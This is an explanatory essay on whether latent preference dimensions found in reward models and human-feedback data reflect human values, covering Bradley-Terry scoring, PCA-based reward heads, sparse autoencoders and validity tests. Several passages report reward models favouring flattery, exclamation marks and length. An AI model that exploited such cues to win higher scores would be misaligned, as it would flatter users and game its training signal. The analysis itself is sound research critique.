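# Do learned preference dimensions match human values? Validating them with human judgement and the psychology of preference

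## What is a latent preference dimension, and what would make it a human value?

A latent preference dimension is a direction or feature that an algorithm finds in data about people's choices between AI answers, without anyone labelling it beforehand. Companies that build chatbots collect many such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores AI answers, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A single score does not show which qualities of an answer earned it, so researchers split reward models and choice data into many dimensions and give them names such as "humor" or "safety". The mathematics that produces a dimension named "humor" does not guarantee that people care about humor or that the model has learned that they do, though the name suggests both.

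### From a choice to a score

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows two answers to the question of why leaves change color in autumn. Answer A begins "Sure! Here is a detailed explanation about why leaves change color!", puts key phrases in bold and credits the red leaves to a fictitious "autumn hormone". Answer B explains in two plain sentences that plants stop making chlorophyll as daylight decreases, so other pigments become visible. Suppose an annotator, a person who compares or rates AI answers, reads both and picks B. In the standard format that *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes, the training data then gain one entry that contains the question, answer B marked "chosen" and answer A marked "rejected", but not her reason for picking B.

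Most reward models learn from such entries through the Bradley-Terry model, a rule that turns two scores into a probability of choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Shinoda and colleagues report that FsfairX, an openly available reward model, scored the false answer A at −3.0312 and the correct answer B at −3.0468. A's lead of 0.0156 gives a 50.4% probability that people prefer A. Despite this small lead, a developer who used FsfairX to sort answers into better and worse would still label the false one as better.

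The minus signs mean nothing in themselves, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant. The rule also assumes that one score per answer is enough. If people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then approaches the nearest set of probabilities the rule can express, with more weight on pairs that occur often in the data. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is a proxy built from comparisons, and that the rule does not imply that human values are literally a single number.

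To compute the score, a language model usually converts the question and answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. The reward model's last layer then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write the score r as w·φ, where w is the list of weights and φ is the embedding.

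In an invented example with three-number embeddings, the weights are (0.8, 0.9, −0.3), answer A's embedding is (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) and answer B's is (0.5, 2.0, 0.5). A scores 2.35 and B scores 2.05, so A leads by 0.3. Subtracting B's embedding from A's gives the embedding difference (1.5, −1.0, 0), and multiplying that by the weights gives the same lead: 1.2 − 0.9 + 0 = 0.3. The first number puts A ahead by 1.2 and the second reduces that lead by 0.9, which leaves A with a 57% chance of being preferred.

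When the annotator chooses B, training adjusts the weights to make that choice more probable, changing each weight in proportion to how much the two answers differ on the corresponding number. One step of moderate size changes the weights to about (0.71, 0.96, −0.30), and the predicted chance of B rises from 43% to 47%. Suppose the first number tracks exclamation marks and the second tracks accuracy. The annotator may have thought only about accuracy, but the step also lowers the weight on exclamation marks because B happened to have fewer of them. If the more accurate answer had also had more exclamation marks, the same choice would have raised that weight. Separating the two features requires many pairs in which they don't vary together.

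### Labelled in advance or named afterwards

A dimension is a direction in the space of embeddings, and an answer's value on it is a number measuring how far the answer's embedding extends in that direction. In the invented case, each of the three numbers is a dimension, and so is any fixed weighted mixture of them. Real embeddings are much longer (Luo and colleagues report 2,048 numbers for one small model and 4,096 for a larger one), and their numbers have no labels.

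Researchers can choose the labels for preference dimensions in advance. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, a simulated forager's reward for a mushroom is a weighted sum of its color, shape and weight. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests reward models on its benchmark's six predefined preference dimensions. The meaning of each dimension is then more or less settled, and the open question is how much it affects the score.

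With latent dimensions, an algorithm first returns a direction, and someone must then work out what it stands for, a step known as post hoc interpretation. Luo and colleagues look at which benchmark categories a direction does best on. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) collects the texts that activate a feature and has GPT-4o write a description of them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, give a language model five pairs of answers with large values on a feature and ask what most clearly distinguishes the answers in each pair. Working in this order is useful because a list drawn up in advance can only test what its compilers already suspected. But the name is then based on a handful of extreme examples, and several descriptions may fit them equally well.

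### A dimension called "warmth"

Suppose an algorithm finds a dimension on which answers score higher the more exclamation marks they contain. The highest-scoring answers begin "Great question!" and "I'm so glad you asked!", so a researcher who reads them names the dimension "warmth". The example is invented, but researchers have studied exclamation marks in real reward models.

Calling a dimension "warmth" can imply that it predicts which answers people choose, that the word describes it, that it causes the reward model's scores, and that it reflects something people value. Any one of these claims can be true while another is false.

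Prediction is the easiest to establish. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) counted exclamation marks in about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two chatbots. The marks appeared in 18.52% of the preferred answers and 15.77% of the rejected ones, so "warmth" would predict these users' choices slightly better than chance. It would do slightly worse than chance in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 made the choices, where 22.50% of preferred and 23.96% of rejected answers had exclamation marks. A predictive claim must therefore name its dataset. The dataset must also contain pairs that differ on the feature, because votes can't show whether users like exclamation marks if both answers in every pair have the same number. Movva and colleagues call the ways in which paired answers differ "measurable preferences",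 and the differences that predict the choice "expressed preferences".

Psychological testing has dealt for decades with the problem of whether a measure's name fits what it measures. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) borrows the field's distinction between a construct, the thing one wants to measure, and an indicator, which one uses to measure it. Here warmth is the construct and the dimension's value is the indicator. The dimension is very reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement gives the same result, because an answer contains the same number of exclamation marks on every count. But this reliability is not evidence that the dimension measures warmth.

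Calling a dimension "warmth" requires evidence that it measures warmth. A measure has convergent validity when it agrees with other measures of the same construct, such as people's ratings of how warm each answer is. It has discriminant validity when it does not also agree with measures of different constructs, such as excitement, length or punctuation count. A "warmth" dimension that actually tracks exclamation marks might show convergent validity on everyday chatbot answers, because friendly answers often contain them. But suppose a user's father has died. The dimension would rank "Here are the forms! Return them by Friday!" as warmer than "I am so sorry. Take all the time you need", because only the first reply has exclamation marks. A check on typical answers could easily miss this failure.

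Movva and colleagues do check the names they give features on new examples. A second language model reads a feature's description and decides which answer in a pair fits it better. They correlate its choices with the feature's values over 300 pairs and call the result fidelity. This would catch a careless name, but the new pairs come from the same dataset as the old ones. A feature named "warmth" could therefore track something that merely correlates with warmth throughout the dataset and still score well. Comparing the feature with an independent instrument is a stricter test, which researchers in the neighboring field of AI models' own preferences have skipped. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) reviews five studies from that field. Together they use four families of instrument, and nobody had compared one family with another on the same models and outcomes.

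Even with a panel of human raters, some ambiguity remains, because one label can cover several qualities. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. "Warm" could similarly mean courteous, affectionate or enthusiastic.

The evidence conflicts on whether exclamation marks cause FsfairX to score an answer higher. Shinoda and colleagues sorted benchmark pairs by whether the better answer had more or fewer exclamation marks than the worse one. FsfairX picked the better answer 90.78% of the time when that answer had more and only 71.13% of the time when it had fewer, which suggests that the marks raise its scores. Zhang and colleagues had tested this more directly by removing the exclamation marks from answers, changing nothing else, and having various models compare the two versions.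 A model unaffected by the marks would favor each version half the time. Counting ties as half, GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, favored the version with exclamation marks in 80.5% of cases, while FsfairX favored it in 28.5%.

So exclamation marks tend to lower FsfairX's scores, and something else must explain the accuracy gap of almost twenty points. Perhaps the pairs in which the worse answer has more exclamation marks are harder. A much larger reward model that Shinoda and colleagues tested also did worse on them, falling from 97.87% to 90.72%. Zhang and colleagues trace FsfairX's behavior to its training data, where exclamation marks were marginally rarer in preferred answers than in rejected ones. A researcher who had only the accuracy figures would have wrongly concluded that exclamation marks raise FsfairX's scores. The claim that "warmth" raises scores is true of GPT-4 Turbo but not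 of FsfairX.

Removing friendliness from an answer, unlike removing punctuation, means rewording it, which changes other things too. *RATE* (2024) rewrites each answer twice, once to change the attribute and once to change it back, so that both of the versions it compares have been through the rewriter. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a reward model's scores by editing in both directions. Adding the supposedly rewarded behavior to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that score. GPT-4o's explanations sounded plausible, but only 35% to 38% passed both tests, depending on the reward model. One pattern that He and colleagues attribute to the reward model RM-Mistral-7B is "conversational rapport framing", meaning higher scores for friendly and validating phrasing. It is the closest real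 match to the invented dimension, and they suspect that it may have more to do with flattery than with better answers.

A feature that affects a reward model's score also doesn't necessarily affect people. Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with annotators' choices but may not cause them, and add that a model can learn such a feature even if it doesn't cause those choices.

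The claim about values is the strongest, and it helps to distinguish values from preferences and cues. A cue is an observable property of an answer, such as an exclamation mark, on which a choice or a score can depend. A preference is a tendency to choose one thing over another in a given comparison. A value is a broader and more lasting standard that a person would stand by on reflection, and by which she may judge some of her own choices mistaken. Many people value kindness, but hardly anyone values the exclamation marks that at best signal it and that a chatbot can easily add.

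Reward models respond to many cues that people do not value. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases such as verbosity, jargon and vagueness, the models' preferences went against the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes emojis and exclamation marks among the attributes to correct for. A dimension labelled "warmth" could therefore strongly affect a model's scores without corresponding to anything people value.

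A preference against a feature is also weak evidence that people don't value it. In one dataset that Movva and colleagues analyzed, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 34 points. Indifference to the environment is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. The annotators had a real preference against those answers, but we can infer little about their values from it.

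Better evidence would come from observing people's choices as circumstances change. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference. It stays the same over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what people actually do, and fits with their related attitudes. A person who values kindness should pick the kinder answer next month as well as today, and should still pick it with the exclamation marks removed. "Warmth" fails that last condition because it measures only the exclamation marks. Preferences about tone also differ between real datasets. Movva and colleagues compared reactions to an informal, expressive style, with jokes, exclamations and emojis, across several datasets. Chatbot Arena users strongly favored it, but annotators of PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and contested topics, disliked it, and their dislike was the largest effect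 of any feature compared.

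## How are preference dimensions found without labels?

Methods that find preference dimensions without labels usually start from differences between the embeddings of answers. They vary in when they use the annotators' choices. Without those choices, an algorithm can find how answers differ but not which differences people like.

### Decomposed Reward Models

Luo and colleagues call their method Decomposed Reward Models. They applied it to about 550,000 comparisons, in which people made some of the choices and GPT models made others. They first run each question and answer through a language model and take the numbers in its second-to-last layer as the embedding φ. For each comparison, they then subtract the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen one's:

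z = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)

The next step is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarizing data that have many numbers per item. PCA treats each difference as a point in a space with 2,048 axes and finds the direction along which the points spread out most. It then finds the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and continues in this way until it has 2,048 directions, called principal components. These are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. Multiplying an eigenvector by Σ changes its length but not its direction, and the scaling factor is the variance along that direction.

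Each component then becomes a reward head, a rule that scores answers. The head for the k-th component, wₖ, gives an answer the score wₖ·φ, just as an ordinary reward model does with its single list of learned weights. PCA does not determine which end of a component is the good one, since a direction from dull to funny is the same component as one from funny to dull. Luo and colleagues therefore make two heads from each component, one for each direction. Their main experiments use 50 components, which gives 100 heads, none of which needs training.

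The last step combines the heads to suit a particular user, based on a few of that user's choices. Each head k gets a loss Lₖ, the average of −log σ(wₖ·z) over those choices, which is low when the head scores the chosen answers well above the rejected ones. The softmax formula turns the losses into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of head k = exp(−Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ)

The user's reward model is the weighted sum of the heads. A head that always scores both answers equally has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, and a perfect head has a loss close to 0, so the perfect head gets only about twice the weight of the useless one. Useless heads do little harm, however, because when a component is useless, it and its opposite get equal weights and cancel out.

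In the experiments, each "user" was a benchmark category, such as humor or safety. Luo and colleagues fitted the weights to 5 or 15 comparisons from a category and tested them on the rest of that category. The weights for humor, for example, therefore show how to combine the heads to sort funny answers from unfunny ones, not what any individual wants.

### Do principal components capture preferences?

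The PCA step has no obvious connection to preferences, so Luo and colleagues offer a derivation that links it to Bradley-Terry training. They first assume that the differences z average to zero. Subtracting the mean from each difference, a step called centering, ensures this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) includes centering in its definition of the method, which Sun co-invented. Luo and colleagues ran PCA with the default settings of scikit-learn, a Python library whose PCA also centers the data, according to its user guide.

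Centering undermines the derivation. The following calculation does not appear in Luo and colleagues' paper, but it uses only their definitions. Bradley-Terry training looks for the weights w that make the average of log σ(u) as large as possible, where u = w·z is the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one. For small leads,

log σ(u) ≈ −log 2 + u/2 − u²/8.

Averaging over all comparisons, and writing m for the mean difference and E[zzᵀ] for the average of z times its own transpose, gives

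average log σ(w·z) ≈ −log 2 + (w·m)/2 − (wᵀE[zzᵀ]w)/8.

The first term is what a model would get by giving every answer the same score. The second carries the preference signal and grows when the chosen answers score higher than the rejected ones on average. The third penalizes spread, because a confident mistake lowers the objective more than a confident success raises it. Centering sets m to zero, which removes the second term. Only the penalty then depends on the weights, so the best weights are all zero. If w must have length one, as Luo and colleagues assume at first, the best direction is the one with the least variance, which PCA ranks last.

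This result holds even without the approximation. Because log σ is concave, the average of log σ(u) cannot exceed −log 2 when the leads average zero. A model that gives every answer the same score already reaches −log 2, so no weights fitted to centered differences can do better by this measure.

Luo and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they leave a constant unspecified. They approximate 1 − σ(u) as ½ + cu and arrive at the equation Σw = (2λ/c)w, where the positive number λ sets the penalty on large weights. This has the same form as the equation for a principal component, but c is −¼, so it becomes Σw = −8λw. A nonzero solution would be a direction with negative variance, which is impossible.

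Without centering, the PCA components don't depend on which answers the annotators chose. Picking the other answer in a pair turns z into −z, and since (−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ, the matrix E[zzᵀ] stays the same. Random choices would therefore give the same components as careful ones. With centering, the covariance matrix is E[zzᵀ] − mmᵀ, where m is the average difference between chosen and rejected answers. The choices then affect the components, but only because subtracting mmᵀ makes that average difference less prominent.

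Suppose that each embedding has two numbers, the first for length and the second for accuracy. The chosen answer's embedding minus the rejected one's is (3, 1) in half the pairs and (−3, 1) in the other half, so the chosen answer is always slightly more accurate but is equally often much longer or much shorter. The first principal component is length, which predicts the choice correctly 50% of the time. Accuracy predicts every choice correctly but comes second. Centering subtracts the mean (0, 1) and leaves differences of (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so accuracy has zero variance. Even without centering, accuracy comes second, because its average square is 1 and that of length is 9. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the original differences, with the norm of its weight vector fixed, would put all its weight on accuracy.

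Luo and colleagues call the relationship in their derivation "approximate rather than exact" and say that it does not make preference learning and PCA equivalent. The method can also work without this relationship, because the choices enter again through the user weights, which Luo and colleagues compute from the differences between chosen and rejected answers. In the invented example, the heads for greater length and for lower length both have a loss of 1.55, the head for accuracy has 0.31 and its opposite has 1.31. Their weights are 15%, 15%, 51% and 19%. The two length heads cancel out, accuracy keeps a net weight of 0.32, and the combined model predicts every choice correctly. The example leaves out that Luo and colleagues also normalize the features at this stage so that very large ones don't dominate. In general, the weight of a head divided by the weight of its opposite equals e to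 the power of the head's average lead on the user's choices, so the user weights bring back the information about the mean that centering removed.

They can do this only for components that have been kept. With two numbers per embedding, both components are kept, but Luo and colleagues kept 50 out of 2,048 or more. A quality that people reliably prefer could be missing from those 50 if paired answers differ in it only slightly. Luo and colleagues found that performance stopped improving beyond 100 heads, and they suggest this is probably because the most meaningful directions come early. Scarce data could also contribute, since they observe that a handful of choices may be too few to weight many heads correctly.

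The embeddings may also already contain information about preferences. Two of the three models that supplied them were reward models, which had learned from people's choices. That training could have spread the embeddings out along directions that predict choices, which would explain why the component with the most variance was also the most accurate overall in both reward models. Embeddings from a chatbot that was not a reward model also gave useful heads, although Luo and colleagues found reward models more effective.

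The PCA components are axes of variation in the answers, although Sun and van der Schaar describe them as the main axes of variation "in human preferences". A component could be rightly named "humor" because some answers are funnier than others, even if annotators did not care about jokes. In Movva and colleagues' terms, PCA therefore finds measurable preferences, while the user weights capture expressed ones.

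### What's In My Human Feedback?

What's In My Human Feedback (WIMHF), a method by Movva and colleagues, first looks for differences between answers, then describes them in words, and only then uses the data on which answer was preferred. Before the first step, the researchers randomly label one answer in each pair A and the other B, so that subtracting B's embedding from A's doesn't reveal the preferred answer.

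Instead of PCA they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few active features from a larger learned set. Theirs learns 32 directions d₁ to d₃₂ and approximates each embedding difference as

difference ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₃₂d₃₂,

where only about four of the values f₁ to f₃₂ differ from zero for a typical pair. During training, the network computes all 32 values for a batch of pairs, sets all but the largest to zero and tries to rebuild the differences from what remains. It then adjusts the directions to reduce the error. An extra term in the training objective also requires the first eight features to give a rough reconstruction on their own, which encourages a mixture of broad and specific features.

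A feature's value can be positive or negative. If a feature tracks emojis, a positive value means answer A has more of them, and a negative value means answer B does. Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive values. When Movva and colleagues tried that design, it tended to learn each concept twice, once for A and once for B.

Dimensions are easier to name when only a few are active for each pair of answers. A pair usually has some value on every principal component, so the pairs that score highest on one component can also differ in dozens of other ways. Movva and colleagues tested this by replacing the sparse autoencoder with PCA and repeating the naming and checking. Averaged over seven datasets, 19.6 of the 32 sparse features received a description that passed their fidelity test, compared with 4.9 of 32 principal components. The 32 unprocessed embedding values with the most variance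 also did better than PCA, at 12.7. The embeddings came from a general-purpose OpenAI model, not a reward model, so the result doesn't directly refute the names that Luo and colleagues gave their heads. But it casts doubt on whether principal components usually have a meaning that fits in a short phrase.

WIMHF can find only differences that the embeddings represent. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. The features therefore can't show how much annotators care about correctness. The embeddings also cover only the answers, not the question. Adding the question did not improve predictions, and Movva and colleagues suspect this is because the answers usually repeat the question's important details.

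Even without annotators' choices, the features show what a dataset can measure. Annotators for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, paired answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether they discuss a topic such as abortion at all. In Community Alignment they differ more in content, for example in whether they mention social justice or take an optimistic view. Movva and colleagues attribute this to how the answers were generated. PRISM's came from 21 language models, whereas Community Alignment's came from one model instructed to produce four answers with diverse values.

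For the second step, GPT-5 writes five candidate descriptions of each feature, each based on a different sample of pairs from the top 5% of the feature's values. Movva and colleagues keep the candidate with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. This threshold is low, because with 300 pairs and 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of roughly 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in the feature's values. The average fidelity of all the sparse features was 0.33. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are incomplete and recommend reading pairs with a range of values before relying on a description.

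The third step brings in the choices through a logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βf + γℓ)

Here f is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, both in standard deviations. The regression estimates the constants α, β and γ from the data. If β is 0.4, for example, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds that A wins by about 1.5, which raises an even chance to 60%.

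The length term matters because annotators in many datasets favor longer answers. Without it, features that mostly track length appear to be separate preferences. But if annotators like detail, which takes more words, controlling for length may hide part of that preference by attributing it to length.

Movva and colleagues estimate each feature's effect separately, so an effect attributed to one feature may come from another that often occurs with it. In votes from Chatbot Arena, for example, avoiding sexual content lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 14 points, possibly because users disliked refusals. But the effect persisted when the researchers controlled for refusals, and also when they removed every pair of answers that included one.

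Refusing a request had the largest effect of any feature in the Arena data, lowering the predicted win rate by 31 points. Annotators of HH-RLHF, a dataset made to train helpful and harmless assistants, showed the opposite preference, and complying with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 14 points. Movva and colleagues then reversed the Arena users' choices in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was largest, and trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its performance on other subjects hardly changed. This shows that the original votes in these pairs cause a reward model to score unsafe answers higher, whereas the regression showed only that refusals and votes are correlated.

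Movva and colleagues also compared how well the features predict people's choices with how well a reward model trained on the same data does. They used the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random pair in which answer A won above a random pair in which answer B won. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The features reached 0.672 on average, and the reward model reached 0.766. The 32 features thus provide about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and the rest comes from aspects of the answers that they don't capture. Tests with annotators' written explanations and with outside researchers also supported the features.

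### Starting from words

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) produces written principles rather than directions, so there are no directions to name. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges answers according to a written list of principles, the constitution. The inverse method starts from the judgements and looks for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those judgements as possible.

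Their algorithm shows a language model one comparison at a time, including the choice, and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. For each comparison, a language model then records whether each remaining principle favors the first answer, favors the second or is irrelevant. The algorithm discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the comparisons or don't help to reproduce the choices. It ranks the others by how many more choices they get right than wrong and keeps the top n.

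Unlike PCA or a sparse autoencoder, this approach uses the choices from the first step from the start, so every candidate is a guess about why someone preferred an answer. But a language model generates the guesses, so they may favour the reasons people conventionally give and leave out strange or embarrassing ones. Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI and found that WIMHF identified more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences. Inverse Constitutional AI did not find the Arena users' preference for unsafe answers.

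Findeis and colleagues tested whether the algorithm could recover rules they had chosen. They made 30 comparisons from three arbitrary rules, which favored cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The resulting constitutions often came close to these rules. In a harder test, they reversed people's choices in the AlpacaEval dataset, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o, given a constitution based on 65 of the reversed choices, agreed with 66% of the choices in a separate test set, compared with 27% when it picked the answer it judged better without a constitution. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions. A principle's success therefore depends partly on the model that applies it, so a low score doesn't prove that the principle misdescribes the annotators.

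### Dimensions of difference between people

The methods described so far mostly look for dimensions in the answers, but another approach looks for them in how people's preferences vary. In a low-rank model, each user's list of weights is a mixture of a few shared directions. For 1,000 users and embeddings of 2,048 numbers, separate lists would require more than two million weights, while a model with five shared directions needs 10,240 numbers for the directions and 5,000 for the users' mixtures. The model can therefore learn something about a person from only a few choices, provided that her preferences resemble some mixture of other people's.

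Sun and van der Schaar describe related models in which the reward depends on a hidden variable learned for each user. In the variational version, one network takes a few of the user's choices and produces a probability distribution over a short hidden vector. The reward model uses that vector as an extra input when it scores an answer. Training favors vectors that predict the user's choices and penalizes distributions far from a standard one, usually a bell curve in every direction. The hidden vector summarizes what distinguishes one user from another, but like a principal component, it has no label. A preference that everyone shares may not appear in it, because the common part of the reward model can account for that preference.

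Movva and colleagues study how individuals differ in their preferences for features that already have descriptions. They let the coefficient β vary between annotators and estimate how much it varies. In Community Alignment, the feature that divided annotators most was the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Paragraphs were the least popular feature overall, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred them. Learning each annotator's taste for paragraphs from up to 16 conversations improved predictions of the same person's other choices, though only by about 1%. A developer can inspect this kind of personalization and decide to adapt to a user's taste in formatting but not to her politics.

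### Why a good fit cannot choose the axes

Suppose a low-rank model has found two shared directions, warmth and accuracy. One user gives warmth a weight of 2 and ignores accuracy, and another gives accuracy a weight of 2 and ignores warmth. An answer with a warmth of 3 and an accuracy of 1 scores 6 for the first user and 2 for the second. If we rotate both axes by 45 degrees, one new axis measures warmth and accuracy together, and the other measures how far warmth exceeds accuracy. The answer's coordinates become about (2.83, 1.41), the first user's weights become (1.41, 1.41) and the second user's become (1.41, −1.41), but both users' scores stay the same.

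The same holds for every answer and every user, so a researcher could not tell which pair of axes is right by collecting more choices. Statisticians call such axes unidentifiable. But the pair she uses greatly affects how she would describe people's preferences. With the original axes, she would report that people differ in how much they value warmth and how much they value accuracy. With the rotated ones, she would report that people agree on wanting good answers but disagree about how to trade warmth against accuracy.

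Psychologists have long known this problem from factor analysis, which explains the answers to many test questions by a few hidden factors. Rotating the factors doesn't change how well they fit, so psychologists use an additional rule to choose a rotation, often one that ties each question strongly to one factor and weakly to the others. Variational models have the same problem, because a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction looks the same after a rotation. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proved more generally that no algorithm can recover separate underlying factors from unlabeled observations without assumptions about the model and the data.

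Each method for finding preference dimensions makes such assumptions. PCA requires its directions to be at right angles and ranks them by variance, but people have no reason to care about a quality just because it varies widely or independently of others. Luo and colleagues point out that a weighted sum of all the components can represent any preference that is linear in the embedding, but so can a weighted sum of the original unlabeled numbers or of any other complete set of axes.

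A sparse autoencoder assumes that two answers differ in only a few ways. This seems more plausible, and it gives a reason to prefer the learned features to most rotations of them, because a rotated set would usually need more features to describe each pair. But it doesn't determine how finely to divide the differences. On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found 24 distinct, well-described features when they allowed 32, and 72 when they allowed 128. The larger sets did not improve predictions across the datasets, and they describe the number of features as a judgment call. Findeis and colleagues similarly describe a constitution as a "non-unique" summary of the choices.

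Movva and colleagues also repeated their analysis of HH-RLHF with a different random starting point and with a different embedding model. They matched each feature to the one with the most similar description in the other run, and judged the pairs they list to be very similar. Most are, but one feature from the original run was about not giving concrete instructions for a harmful or rude act, while its closest match with the other embedding model was about brief answers that lack specific information. A researcher would probably classify the feature under safety based on the first description and under level of detail based on the second.

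## Does a high benchmark score show what a dimension means?

Luo and colleagues used test results to link their heads to human concerns. They scored the answers in several labeled test sets with each of the 100 heads with the most variance, and reported which head did best in each category. On Gemma-2B-RM, the smaller of their two reward models, head 9 picked the right answer in 96.4% of the humor pairs, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary reward model with a single trained head. They conclude that the heads are interpretable and "align well with certain preference attributes".

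### What the humor pairs test

The humor pairs come from Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a test set introduced in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024). GPT-4 Turbo received a question and a few categories from a list of 40, such as "Humor and Entertainment Value" or "Scientific Rigor". It turned two of them into specific criteria and wrote one answer to suit each. In one example, the user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion is the use of verified nutritional and historical facts, and the other is discussion of the economic impact on the food industry. When people judged 100 samples without seeing the intended choice, they agreed with it 97% of the time.

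This agreement shows that people can tell which answer fits a given criterion, not that they want answers to be funny. It also doesn't show that the 40 categories are distinct. GPT-4 wrote the categories to be mutually exclusive, but they include both "User-Friendliness" and "User Experience".

A head that receives only the question and the answers has no information about which criterion applies, so its ranking of each pair must be right under one criterion and wrong under the other. A high humor score means that the head ranks answers written to be funny above answers to the same questions written for some other purpose. It may respond to jokes, but also to informal wording or a lack of technical terms.

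*MiCRo* (2025), which uses the same test set, lists 84 humor pairs and 89 user-friendliness pairs. Luo and colleagues' percentages are consistent with head 9 getting 81 of the humor pairs and 71 of the user-friendliness pairs (79.8%) right. None of the other 99 heads did better on user-friendliness, and only head 26 did as well. Head 9 could therefore be named "user-friendliness" as reasonably as "humor", even though its accuracy is lower on user-friendliness. On Llama3-8B-RM, the larger reward model, one of the two best heads for humor was also the best for linguistic creativity.

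A good score on humor is convergent evidence for naming a head "humor", but discriminant evidence would have to come from the head's scores in the other categories. *MiCRo* trains ten heads together as a mixture of Bradley-Terry models and reports how each performs in nine RPR categories. Two of the heads score 96% and 94% on humor, but the first scores 38% on clarity and 23% on scientific rigor, while the second scores 92% and 89%. A researcher who looked only at the humor scores would give both heads the same name, although they disagree about most of the pairs that test clarity or rigor. A high humor score isn't unusual either, since an ordinary reward model with one head scored 88%.

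Luo and colleagues also compared the weights their method gives the heads in different categories. The weights for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for humor and for linguistic creativity, and Luo and colleagues suggest that some attributes may be redundant. So if a head does well in all three categories, the test can't show whether that head tracks humor, storytelling or something they share.

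### The best of a hundred heads

Reporting the best of many heads also inflates the score. Suppose all 100 heads choose at random. Each gets 42 of the 84 humor pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 pairs (√84/2). The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best head should get about 53.5 pairs right, an accuracy of 0.64, without responding to humor. If the 100 heads are 50 components and their opposites, as in Luo and colleagues' later experiments, the expected maximum is almost the same.

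Head 9's 0.964 is far above 0.64, so luck of this kind can't explain it. But coin flips are too weak a comparison because they are independent, while the funnier answers in the 84 pairs probably differ from their partners in similar ways, for example by being more casual. In the extreme case where the embedding difference is the same in every pair, any direction gets either all the pairs right or all of them wrong, so half of all random directions would score 100% on humor.

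A less extreme case gives a similar result. The margin by which a head scores the funnier answer above the other is the sum of a part that is the same for all pairs and a part that varies from pair to pair. Suppose the varying part has a standard deviation of 1, and the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.5 across random directions. The best of 100 random directions then has a shared part of about 1.25, enough to rank 89% of the pairs correctly. These figures are invented, but they show that a score coin flips would almost never produce can be ordinary for the best of 100 directions drawn at random from the same embedding space.

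A fair test would draw 100 random directions, find the best humor score among them, and repeat this many times to see how often that score reaches 81 out of 84. This would take little compute, because scoring an answer only requires multiplying two vectors. Luo and colleagues compare their method with random heads only after combining 100 of them, and they don't report how well the best single random head does on each attribute.

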